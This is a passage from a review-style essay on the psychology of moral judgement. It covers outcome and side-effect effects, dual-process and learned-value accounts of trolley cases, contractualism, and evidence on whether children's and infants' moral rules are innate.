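The philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) investigated how much of the outcome effect comes from such inferences. According to Kupfer and colleagues, they found that severe harms made people see the agent as more negligent and therefore judge more harshly. Severe harms also led to stiffer penalties after the researchers had adjusted for perceived negligence. Kupfer and colleagues cite Nobes and others (2023), who also found a direct effect of outcomes, especially on punishment. But the adjustment relies on participants' own ratings of negligence, and if these are imprecise, part of the indirect effect will look direct.

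Kneer and Machery also had people judge a lucky and an unlucky agent together. The great majority then thought the two equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. Punishment still depended more on the outcome. So most people do not seem to endorse moral luck in judgements of wrongness and blame, even though outcomes influence those judgements when they see only one case. A sceptic could say that showing people both cases pressures them to be consistent, but Rawls and Mahlmann would want to use this sort of considered judgement.

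Negligence can explain why people blame Grace for an accident, but it doesn't easily explain why they blame failed attempts less than successful ones. If Jenny wants to burn her partner and expects to succeed, it hardly matters how careful she was. Yet in Cushman's first experiment, the gap between wrongness and blame was largest for failed attempts in which the agent both wanted to cause harm and believed they would. Perhaps people think of blame partly as answering for a harm, and a failed attempt causes none.

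### The side-effect effect

In Mikhail's account, a reader works out what the agent intends and then uses this to judge the act. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found evidence in 2003 that people's moral judgement of an act can also affect whether they think it was intentional. In his best-known story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

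Knobe asked participants whether the chairman had brought about the side effect intentionally. In the harm version, 82% said he had, while in the help version, 77% said he had not. Researchers have repeatedly replicated this difference, known as the side-effect effect, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

In both stories, the chairman wants profit, foresees the effect on the environment, and is indifferent to it. His two act trees have the same shape, with profit at the top and the environment on a branch. People should therefore call both effects intentional if "intentionally" covers whatever an agent foresees, as it often does in law, and neither if it covers only the agent's ends and means. Neither definition would lead them to call the harm intentional but not the help.

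The effect fits Knobe's later claim, in *Action trees and moral judgment* (2010), that moral judgements can change an act tree. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) reports evidence that moral judgements sometimes also affect judgements about causes.

The chairman stories alone do not show that a verdict on the whole act affects the tree. In Mikhail's model, the reader first labels effects as good or bad, so a difference between harm and help could enter at that stage. But the model's presumption of good intentions would make the chairman's help intentional and his harm unintentional, the opposite of what people say. His declared indifference may cancel the presumption, but that still doesn't explain why 82% call the harm intentional.

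Some explanations of the effect are a bigger problem for Mikhail than others. According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible that people sometimes judge a side effect morally before they decide whether it was intentional. Kupfer and colleagues describe theories of motivated blame, in which a harmful outcome makes people want to condemn the agent, which leads them to exaggerate his bad intentions. In both explanations, a moral reaction comes before the judgement of intention.

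A third explanation is that people choose their answer for what it communicates. "He didn't harm it intentionally" sounds like an excuse, and people who blame the chairman may not want to offer him one. If so, their answers are weak evidence of how they represent his plan.

The effect may also arise because breaking a norm intentionally and complying with one intentionally require different states of mind. Knowingly breaking a norm may be enough to count as breaking it intentionally, but a person complies intentionally only if they are trying to comply. The chairman meets the first standard but not the second. If so, people need to know which norms apply before they can judge whether he acted intentionally, but they do not need to have condemned him.

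Some evidence from trolley-like cases also favours the view that judgements of intention come before moral judgements. Most of Levine and colleagues' participants condemned the agent who killed five people to save one, yet nearly all of them attributed a good purpose to him. Cushman and Young found that the distinction between means and side effects influences judgements of intention even in stories with no moral content, and that it affects moral judgement through these judgements of intention. Moral evaluation clearly influences whether people apply the word "intentionally" to a foreseen side effect, but it is less clear that it often moves an event from a branch of the act tree to the main line, as it would have to do to change the model's verdict in a trolley case.

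### When intentions count for less

Kupfer and colleagues argue that people use information about mental states selectively, because working out what somebody intended takes effort and may give the wrong answer. They propose that people make this effort when accuracy is worth it, for instance when deciding whether to trust somebody again, and rely more on outcomes when the main aim is deterrence. The weight people give to intentions also seems to differ between societies.

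Group loyalty can affect how much an excuse reduces blame. When strong partisans in an American study learned that a violation was accidental or that the person had a good reason for it, they reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer belonged to the other party than if he belonged to their own. They could understand the excuse in either case, so the difference was in how much they let it count.

Offences against purity, such as breaking taboos about food or sex, once looked like a clear exception to the rule that intent matters. Early studies found that intent mattered less for disgusting acts than for harmful ones, and Young and Saxe (2011) concluded that harm and purity have "distinct cognitive signatures". One explanation was that disgust evolved to protect people from contamination, and a contaminated person is dangerous even if the contamination was accidental.

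Kupfer and colleagues reject this exception. In more recent studies, including one in Iran, the disgusting and harmful stories gave the same amount of information about intent, and intent mattered equally in both. They also think the argument from disgust confuses two reactions. A witness to a stabbing feels horror whatever the attacker intended, but his intention still strongly influences how she judges him. Similarly, accidentally violating a taboo may be as disgusting as doing so deliberately without seeming as wrong. This is a good argument, and matching the information is the right way to test it. Kupfer is an author of some of the studies, so replications by other teams would be useful.

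Under strict liability, a court can find somebody guilty or liable with little or no proof of a guilty mind. American examples include selling alcohol to a minor and driving under the influence. Many places used to excuse owners for their dog's first bite because they could not have known the dog was dangerous, but now hold them responsible for it. Lawmakers defend such rules by arguing that mental states are hard to prove, or that the owner or seller is best placed to prevent the harm.

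Neither reason implies that the person acted wrongly. Someone who sells beer to a teenager with a convincing fake identity card may have to pay a fine even if everybody agrees he did nothing wrong. Cushman's results suggest that ordinary people can also separate wrongness from punishment. But the example raises a problem for Mikhail, who takes his rules from law. Some legal rules exist because they are cheap to enforce, so a rule's use in court is not enough to show that it is part of anybody's moral grammar.

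Kupfer and colleagues' account may be too flexible, because it can explain both why people consider intentions (the benefits exceeded the costs) and why they ignore them (the costs were higher). To test it, researchers would have to measure the costs and benefits independently or derive predictions in advance. One prediction is that people will look for more information about a relative's intentions than about a stranger's, and give more weight to information that excuses the relative. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have directly tested whether relationships affect how people perceive a wrongdoer's state of mind.

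## Emotion, learned action values and agreement as rival explanations

A rival to moral grammar has to predict much the same verdicts without an innate set of moral rules. It should explain why most people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing someone in front of it, why muscular force matters mainly when the agent uses the victim, and why people often can't explain their answers. The main candidates rely on emotional reactions, values people have learned to attach to actions, or what people would agree to.

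### An alarm and a calculation

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory treats the footbridge case as a conflict between two mental processes. The thought of hurting somebody in a direct, personal way triggers a quick emotional response against doing it, while slower, controlled reasoning compares harms and benefits and favours saving the larger number. Most people follow the emotional response in Footbridge. Bystander doesn't trigger that response, so the reasoning determines their judgement.

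Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, scanned people's brains while they considered personal and impersonal moral dilemmas. They called a dilemma personal if the act would do serious bodily harm to a particular person and would not merely deflect an existing threat. Regions that other studies had linked to emotion were more active for personal dilemmas than for impersonal ones. A later imaging study by Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, also found a role for areas associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control.

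Brain damage is better evidence of causes than brain scans are. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps to process emotion. Michael Koenigs and others reported in 2007 that patients with damage there were unusually willing to harm one person for the sake of several. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, such patients typically answer moral dilemmas normally unless the act involves serious bodily harm. In those cases they choose the utilitarian option more often and more quickly than other people, and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rises less. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger skin responses are less inclined to endorse the harm.

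Loss of emotion is not a complete explanation, however. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the same patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, adds another complication. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of the utilitarian option less often than healthy people and showed more arousal. This fits the idea of an alarm, but also suggests that the calculation depends on more than abstract reasoning.

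Patients with ventromedial damage also tend to ignore intentions, and judge accidents and failed attempts mostly by their outcomes. Defenders of moral grammar can reply that this might explain why such patients accept the push. In Mikhail's model, a reader has to work out the agent's plan before she can classify the push as a battery used as a means. A patient who pays no attention to plans might therefore accept it for that reason rather than because he feels less. Researchers cannot tell from his verdict alone which explanation is right. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe the region's precise function as still unsettled. Greene himself later proposed, with Amitai Shenhav, that it helps to integrate different assessments into one judgement.

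Mikhail's main objection is that the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas puts cases in the wrong groups. Hank, Oscar and Ned all deflect a train, so all three acts are impersonal, yet far more of his participants accepted Hank's act than Ned's. Victor, who drops a man through a trapdoor, fits neither group well. Too few participants accepted his act for it to belong with the impersonal cases, and if it is personal, the distinction doesn't explain why even fewer accepted the push.

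Greene and his colleagues accepted that they needed a better distinction, and their 2009 experiments replaced "personal" with personal force. They then had to explain why force matters so much more when the victim is a means. Cushman (2014) describes their answer in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*. When people plan an action, they represent a goal, the steps towards it and their own muscle movements. A mechanism that checks such plans for harm would reject the push. It would miss side effects, because they are not steps in the plan, and harms that the planned movement does not directly produce. People can still take side effects into account through cost-benefit reasoning, but force makes no difference to that reasoning.

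This mechanism would regulate a person's own behaviour, but participants in most experiments judge somebody else's. Cushman and a colleague have suggested that people judge another person's act partly by imagining doing it themselves.

### Values learned from past actions

Anyone who does not believe in innate moral rules has to explain where the trigger for an emotional alarm comes from. In 2013, Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett each proposed an answer based on reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and people learn which actions are worth choosing.

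A model-based learner predicts what each action will lead to this time and compares the outcomes. A model-free learner instead stores a value for each action, based on how well that action turned out in the past, and makes no predictions. Experiments on rats show the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it no longer wants to eat. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing the lever but leaves the food on the floor, because its stored value for pressing has not changed even though it no longer wants the food.

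The same thing can happen with pushing. Suppose a child pushes another child three times, and each time the other child cries and an adult gets angry, an outcome that counts as −8. In a simple model-free learner, the value of pushing starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new outcome, to −4, then −6, then −7. Throwing switches has mostly turned lights on and off, so its value stays at 0. Now assume that each life counts as 1 and that people add the value of the lives to the learned value of the action.

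| Act | Model-based value (net lives saved) | Model-free value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch in Bystander | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Push the man in Footbridge | +4 | −7 | −3 |
| Push a dummy heavy enough to stop the trolley | +5 | −7 | −2 |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the usual verdicts on Bystander and Footbridge without any rule about battery or double effect. In the last row, the push hurts nobody and saves five people, yet the −7 still counts against it because that value was learned from earlier pushes and doesn't depend on what this one will cause.

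In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman and three co-workers asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun in an experimenter's face, after explaining that the acts were harmless. These people's blood vessels constricted more (a sign of stress) than those of people who watched similar acts or made harmless movements that took equal effort. So people seem to be averse to performing the act itself, in addition to any concern for the victim. But this stress response isn't a moral judgement, and some of it may have come from the awkwardness of pretending to shoot a stranger.

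Few people have ever pushed someone off a bridge, so the theory of learned action values depends on people generalising from milder experiences. Cushman suggests that the mind stores a single value for something like personal force, rather than separate values for hitting, kicking and slapping, and that this value extends to acts the person has never tried. This is plausible, but the theory needs an independent way to identify the relevant features, because a theorist who chooses them after seeing the trolley data has as much freedom as one who chooses the rules of a grammar.

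### Why the plan matters

Some people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect, even when nobody pushes anyone. A negative value learned for pushing cannot explain this smaller effect. Cushman's 2014 review compares several other explanations.

Some psychologists think the means effect comes from how the harm is caused. On their view, people object to more direct ways of causing harm, or to acts that intervene on the victim rather than on the trolley. Cushman agrees that these things matter, but the means effect remains in some pairs of stories that control for them. He also cites the nonmoral stories he used with Young. In one, a man steers his boat over to photograph some seals, and seaweed falls off the back. Participants did not see him as more of a cause when losing the seaweed was a means than when it was a side effect.

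They did think he had done it more intentionally. This fits Cushman and Young's two-step explanation, in which people see harm used as a means as more intentional than harm caused as a side effect, and so condemn it more. The means effect also appears for failed attempts to do harm but not for accidents.

The explanation raises the question of why it should matter whether a harm is part of a plan. Cushman imagines a man who locks a meat freezer for the weekend, knowing that his uncle is inside. The uncle's death plays no part in the man's plan, but the man is obviously dangerous. What people believe and want is a good guide to whether they will do harm again, and they usually foresee and want the harms they plan. Cushman thinks a harm used as a means may therefore resemble a typical intentional harm, and that people condemn it slightly more for that reason.

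He also develops an explanation based on learned values. Someone making a sandwich has to choose a next step, such as getting bread, and cannot consider every possible step. Model-free learning can help by storing a value for adopting a particular sub-goal in a particular situation. "Harm a person" is a sub-goal that has usually ended badly, so any plan that includes it gets a negative value. A harmful side effect is not a sub-goal, so only model-based reasoning takes it into account.

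If this is right, the distinction between means and side effects should also affect choices that have nothing to do with morality. Cushman describes preliminary, unpublished results from a story in which people decide whether to smear animal faeces on themselves to deter a hungry wolf. He reports that the distinction influenced even this purely selfish choice. A published replication would be valuable, because neither a rule about battery nor the two-step explanation predicts this result.

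Both of Cushman's preferred explanations treat the means effect as a by-product. People would distinguish harmful means from harmful side effects because of how they attribute intentions or how they plan, not because they have a moral principle about it. He gives two reasons to doubt that the distinction is a design feature of moral judgement, as moral grammar suggests. First, the victims die either way, so it is hard to see why natural selection would favour a rule that treats the two cases differently. Second, the effect is too small to come from a strict prohibition.

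The argument from size is stronger, because Mikhail could be right that people apply the distinction even if it has no evolutionary purpose. Cushman summarises Mikhail's rules as prohibitions on homicide, not battery, but this makes little difference because the ban on battery as a means is just as strict.

### If everyone felt free to do it

Agreement-based theories begin with a different sort of case. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies acts that harm nobody if a few people do them but harm everybody if many do. In its main story, John is on holiday, fishing in a lake, and a new hook would let him catch far more fish. Nothing bad will happen if fewer than three people use the hook, but the fish will die out by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John knows that nobody else will use it, and there is no rule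 against it.

When none of the other holidaymakers wanted the new hook, 76% of participants said John could use it. When all of them wanted it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% said he could. His act has the same harmless result in both versions.

Levine and colleagues think that some participants ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This is different from asking what would happen if everyone did it, which would make it wrong to become a dentist. Most people do not want to be dentists, so society can safely leave them free to choose. What matters is how many people would act if they felt free to, and the model is a formula for the probability that somebody judges the act acceptable:

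P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would like to act, U(n) is everyone's total welfare if they all do, and U(0) is total welfare if nobody does. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. If losing the fish counts as one unit of welfare, the formula with τ = 1.39 and β = −1.15 gives 76% when U(0) − U(n) is 0, and 44% when it is 1.

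Two adjustable numbers can always reproduce two percentages, so matching them is no evidence for the model. Levine and colleagues tested it properly by using six numbers of interested people, from 0 to 19, and two versions of the story with different thresholds at which the fish died out. Approval fell most steeply where the number of interested people passed that version's threshold, and the same values of τ and β fitted both versions.

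Other experiments ruled out some alternative explanations. When the others held back from using the hook out of loyalty to traditional methods, 93% of participants accepted John's act if the fish were in no danger, and 51% if they were. So participants were not just inferring from the others' restraint that the group had a norm against the hook. In a version about motor oil, John ran a tour boat and would not suffer if the fish died out, while the fishermen would. Approval still fell by 29 percentage points when many people wanted to use the oil, so participants were not just thinking about John's own interests.

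Only a minority seem to reason like this. Of the people who judged the story at all six levels of interest, 55% always accepted John's act, 18% always rejected it, and 27% changed their answer. These figures leave out the half of the original 700 participants who failed control questions. Excluding people who did not accept that the others would leave the hook alone makes sense, but losing so many makes it hard to say how common this reasoning is in general.

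Children showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Levine and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 11 whether a boy may take a stone from a path for his collection. In one kind of story the other children wanted stones too, and in the other kind they did not. Of the 180 children who judged both kinds, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. This is modest evidence against Kohlberg's view that people typically reason like this only after philosophical training.

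John's hook is a difficult case for a fixed list of prohibitions. He commits no battery and puts nobody at risk, so Mikhail's principle of natural liberty allows him to use it. Learned values do not easily explain the result either, because John would perform the same action in both versions. Universalization, however, does not explain the footbridge verdict. If everybody felt free to push one person to save five, more people would survive, at least if nobody changed their behaviour out of fear. Levine and colleagues present universalization as one mechanism among several and do not claim that it is the dominant one.

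### Agreement on a budget

Universalization is part of a broader theory that Levine, Chater and colleagues set out in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They think that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit everyone, and that an ideal moral judgement is one that rational bargainers would agree to.

Their standard example of such an agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose two people must share ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is highest ($20) if the second person gets all ten, but the first person would never agree to that. The product is highest if they take five each, gaining $5 and $10.

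Negotiating every decision would take too long, so people use shortcuts. They can imagine what others would agree to or copy an earlier agreement. They can also settle on general standards, such as how much weight to give one another's welfare or which actions to forbid. The theory therefore treats utilitarian and deontological thinking as two quick ways to approximate agreement. A ban on pushing people, for example, would usually produce acceptable results without bargaining.

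Some experiments support the idea. In one, somebody can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. People's verdicts depended on whether the neighbour's share would be large enough that they would have agreed, and models based only on rules or welfare fitted these verdicts less well. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have since worked towards a probabilistic model of such imagined bargains. The theory also predicts that people will put more effort into a judgement when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *resource rational moral judgment*, found that higher stakes made people more likely to use an effortful method instead of following a general rule.

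Levine and Chater's group accept that the theory does not explain why people condemn victimless offences, and that it has trouble with exploitation. A worker with no better option may agree to terrible pay, and the bargaining solution favours the stronger side, but many people still think the arrangement is wrong.

In June 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two bargaining outcomes that the theory would favour. Over 80% judged one of them immoral, and a plurality judged the other immoral. This directly tests the claim that people's moral ideal is a rational bargain, though with only two scenarios. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, points to judgements about beings who cannot bargain, and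 adds that the theory's rivals can explain more than its proponents allow.

Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that computing capacity alone decides which method people use. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, argue that a theorist could combine the assumption that people have limited mental resources with a different goal, such as producing the best overall consequences. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the reply by the theory's proposers, uses the commentaries to revise their ideas.

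Lieder and colleagues' point is especially important for trolley cases. If six people do not know which of them will be on the bridge and which on the track, each has a one in six chance of dying if they allow the push and a five in six chance if they forbid it. The odds are the same in Bystander, so on these assumptions they should allow both acts. A contractualist can say that most people reject the push because they are applying a useful general rule outside its proper range. But a utilitarian can say that too, so the footbridge verdict is not evidence for one view over the other.

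### What would tell the theories apart

Some of the best-known findings hardly separate the theories at all.

| Finding | Bearing on the theories |
|---|---|
| Most people accept the switch in Bystander and reject the push | Fits them all, though agreement needs help from a stored rule |
| People often cannot explain their verdicts | Fits any theory in which the process is unconscious |
| Ventromedial damage makes people more willing to accept direct harm | Favours emotion and learned values, but a grammar needs the ability to read intentions, which is also impaired |
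| Force matters mainly when the victim is a means | Favours the inspection of action plans |
| Pretend violence is stressful even though nobody gets hurt | Favours learned action values |
| Some people object to a harmless act if many others would like to do it | Favours universalization |

The theories also answer somewhat different questions. Mikhail's model describes what people have to work out from a story, the learned-value theory proposes how the brain does it, and contractualism is mainly about what moral judgement is for. A theory of a computation and a theory of its mechanism can both be true, just as a description of addition is compatible with an account of how someone adds on an abacus. Cushman's account of sub-goals also requires something like an act tree, since a mind can attach a bad value to a harmful step only if it distinguishes the steps of a plan from their side effects.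 Levine, Leslie and Mikhail's evidence for act trees therefore supports both Mikhail's model and Cushman's account.

The two accounts differ on what happens once the tree is complete. A mechanism that carried out Mikhail's rules would reject every battery used as a means, however much good it did, and would produce no reluctance to smear dung on oneself to escape a wolf. Learned values produce a reluctance that varies in strength, that a large enough benefit can outweigh, and that extends to acts no moral rule forbids. The divided verdicts on Ned and the small size of the means effect fit learned values better than strict rules. Mikhail could remove much of this disagreement by giving his rules weights instead of making them absolute. The two accounts would then differ mainly on whether the weights are specifically moral and whether people get them from experience.

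## Whether the rules are innate or learned

The main argument for innate moral rules follows one of Chomsky's about language. He argued that children master grammatical rules that the sentences they hear do not reveal, so they must start with some knowledge of what grammars are like. Mikhail, Dwyer and others think something similar is true of morality, and call their argument the poverty of the moral stimulus. It runs roughly as follows:

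1. Young children's moral judgements depend on abstract distinctions, for example between intended and accidental harm, or between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.
2. What children see and hear fits many different rules, and adults rarely teach these distinctions, because most adults cannot state them all.
3. A learner without any specifically moral knowledge would not reliably arrive at these rules from such evidence.
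4. So children must start with some specifically moral knowledge.

"Innate" here means that children do not get the knowledge from evidence. An innate trait can appear long after birth, as adult teeth do.

### What children know about intent

The first premise is fairly well supported for intent. Mikhail (2007) cited studies in which three- and four-year-olds used an agent's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result. In others, five- and six-year-olds excused people who were mistaken about the facts, but not people who were mistaken about what is right. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, add that three- and four-year-olds typically think hitting would be wrong even where no rule forbids it, and even if adults allowed it. So they are not just repeating what adults tell them.

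But children need to understand intentions for many other reasons, such as predicting what people will do next. Once a child can do this, she has good reason to care whether somebody hurt her on purpose, because it helps her decide whom to avoid. The early use of intent is therefore weak evidence for specifically moral knowledge. The distinction between means and side effects would be better evidence, because children have less obvious use for it.

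### Trolley problems for children

Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian (2010) asked children aged 3 to 5 to judge versions of Bystander and Footbridge. Bucciarelli (2015), in *Moral dilemmas in females*, reports that 88% thought it right to pull a cord to divert the danger, and 25% thought it right to push a person. She also describes an unpublished study by Mikhail of 30 children aged 8 to 12. Of those who read about a battery as a side effect, 93% accepted the act, compared with 40% of those who read about a battery as a means.

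Bucciarelli objects that the children could have given these answers without following the stories. The younger ones were asked about either pulling a cord or pushing a person, and preschoolers know that pushing people is naughty. This is a good objection to treating the results as evidence of double effect. A child who applies "don't push" to the footbridge case is using a moral rule, but one that adults teach explicitly and often.

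Bucciarelli's two experiments compared fifth-grade children, adolescents and adults. The girls were more willing than the women to accept an act that helped the larger number of people. She had predicted this from a theory that moral judgement is ordinary reasoning and that children, who have less working memory, tend to consider one possibility at a time. Mikhail holds that the distinction between means and side effects does not change between the ages of 8 and 65, so a shift with age seems to conflict with his view. However, a girl could draw the same distinction as a woman and give it less weight. Bucciarelli does not extend her conclusion to males, because all but one of her adult participants were women.

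Drop Man makes it possible to separate the effect of physically pushing someone from the effect of intending to use him as a means. Dworazik and colleagues (2019) used it with 56 German mothers and their children aged three to six, replacing the trolley with a rolling ball that would hurt children but not kill them. Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Early ethics*, repeated the study with 75 mother-child pairs at a children's hospital in Mexico City. The table shows how many participants in each group chose to act.

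| | Bystander | Drop Man | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| German mothers | 79% | 36% | 18% |
| German children | 77% | 57% | 55% |
| Mexican mothers | 83% | 60% | 23% |
| Mexican children | 65% | 55% | 45% |

Both groups of mothers became less willing to act at each step. The German children objected to using a child to stop the ball, but they judged pushing him and dropping him through a hatch almost the same. Neither step made a statistically significant difference among the Mexican children. Some of the test statistics in the Mexican article do not match their p-values, so the percentages are a better guide.

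Jean-Tron and colleagues conclude that the Mexican children had not yet acquired either principle, and suggest that culture, income or chronic illness might explain why they differed from the German children. But the difference may not be real. The fall from Bystander to Drop Man was about 20 points in Germany and about 10 in Mexico, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size in samples this small.

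The study was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. The researchers calculated its sample size for the correlation between mothers and children, not for the comparison between stories. If 40% of children changed their answer from one story to the other, a study of 75 children would have about a 30% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points and about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20. The Mexican children's answers do fall in the same order as their mothers', with a gap of 20 points between Bystander and Footbridge, but the researchers did not test that difference.

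Many of the children may not have understood the task. In a control story, diverting the ball would hurt five children to spare one, and the Mexican children showed no clear preference against it. In another story, 39% of the Mexican children and 37% of the German children would have let the ball hit a child to save a set of toys. Children who answer this way may have the principle of double effect but be unable to apply it to a story with seven characters and a ball, or they may just like the idea of pulling a lever.

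The question was also not ideal, because it was about whether the character should act, while moral grammar is about whether she is permitted to. In Mikhail's model, the passer-by in Bystander is free to leave the switch alone, so a child who prefers not to act does not contradict the model.

None of this refutes an innate moral grammar, which might mature slowly, but a distinction that appears late undermines the argument for one. The argument's first premise is that children know more than they could have learned, and the later a distinction appears, the more time they have had to learn it. A nativist who explains the Mexican results by slow maturation cannot also cite early competence in double effect as evidence that nobody taught it.

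In Germany, children gave the same answer as their own mothers 71% of the time, against 57.5% for random pairs. In Mexico, the figures were 56% and 48%, with no significant agreement on any single story. These results show some family resemblance, but they do not show whether the children learned their answers, because parents pass on genes as well as opinions.

### Helpers and hinderers

Infants have had less time to learn, so evidence of moral knowledge in the first year would support nativism much more strongly. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and two colleagues showed babies a wooden shape with googly eyes that appeared to be trying to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Reinecke (2025) reports in *Are babies moral blank slates?* that 88% of the ten-month-olds and all of the six-month-olds then reached for the helper.

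*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) argued that babies may simply like whatever they associate with bouncing, since the climber bounced when it reached the top. The critics shifted the babies' preferences by changing when the climber bounced. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that pitted the bouncing against social information. She concluded that babies prefer the helper when the climber gazes towards its goal, which shows that it is trying to get there. In the critics' version, its eyes did not point towards the goal.

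Later replications did not depend on such a mistake. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Half of their infants (16 of 32) reached for the helper. ManyBabies, an international consortium, then ran a much larger test. Its report, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), with Hamlin as senior author, covers 567 infants aged about five and a half to ten and a half months, from 37 laboratories on five continents. About 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

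The ManyBabies study is by far the best test of the hill experiment, and it makes the original percentages very hard to believe. It does not rule out a weak preference, or one that depends on how the scene is presented, since ManyBabies showed infants a video and Hamlin's team performed a live puppet show. Reinecke quotes Michael Frank, who founded the consortium, warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong.

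Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, used a different show, in which one rabbit returns a bear's lost ball and another runs off with it. Of 24 infants who watched on a screen at home, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. If this result holds up, video alone does not explain the ManyBabies failure. But when one of the rabbits acted out of character in its last appearance, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful one, and the researchers' analyses gave conflicting results on whether the infants had a preference. When the out-of-character act came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference.

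Woo and colleagues maintain that infants prefer helpers overall, because studies have found the preference with many kinds of characters and of good and bad behaviour, and a meta-analysis supports it. The main meta-analysis they cite dates from 2018, before the ManyBabies study, and meta-analyses can overestimate an effect if small studies with null results stay unpublished. Other nativists rely less on evidence about helping. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* proposes that infants have a concept of justice with four components, and finds some evidence for three of them: impartiality, agency and obligatoriness.

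Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, reject the idea of an innate moral core. They review tasks on empathy, theory of mind, helping, fairness, aggression, hierarchy and the distinction between morals and conventions, and argue that either the findings do not replicate reliably or infants could pass without understanding anything moral. In their view, the earliest clear evidence of morality comes at 18 to 24 months, when children recognise themselves and can grasp that another person has separate feelings. That is still early, but by then children have had a year and a half of family life from which they could have learned.

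Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, this would give moral grammar only limited support. Reaching for one puppet shows which one an infant likes, but she may have no opinion about whether the other was allowed to take the ball. The helper also produces the better result for the climber, so an infant who cared only about outcomes could prefer the helper too. No study described here tests whether infants distinguish means from side effects.

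### How much evidence children get

The second premise is weaker for morality than for language. Parents correct a child's behaviour throughout the day but her grammar only occasionally. Dahl and Srinivasan note that infants help and hit people increasingly often by their first birthday, and that their families respond with strong encouragement and disapproval.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a leading critic of moral nativism, argues that this feedback is informative as well as plentiful. Parents may punish a child who hits somebody, or point to the victim's tears, but they are more likely to tell a child who eats with her fingers that "we don't do that here". Children could therefore learn the difference between moral and conventional rules from how adults react to violations. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a broader case in *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010). He accepts that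 moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an evolved adaptation, but thinks it develops reliably because adults organise the environment in which children learn.

A nativist can accept all of this and still argue that the evidence children get is ambiguous. "Don't push your sister" could express a rule about pushing, about sisters, about making people cry, or about making them cry on purpose. Parents almost never discuss whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and Cushman and colleagues' participants could rarely state that difference even when they had relied on it. But adults can teach a distinction without stating it. If they regularly react more angrily to one kind of harm than to another, a child can pick up the pattern, as she picks up the local accent.

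So children get a lot of evidence about the rule but are never told it explicitly. Whether they can learn the rule from this evidence depends on how well they generalise.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and four co-authors, challenges the third premise. It uses Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with several hypotheses and shifts her confidence towards those that make the evidence more probable. Its explanation relies on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. A child who hears "dog" applied to three Dalmatians could take it to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If it meant animals, it would be a strange coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians, so the narrower meanings become more probable.

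The same reasoning applies to prohibitions. Suppose a child is considering two rules:

- **Narrow rule:** do not hurt people.
- **Broad rule:** do not hurt people or let them get hurt.

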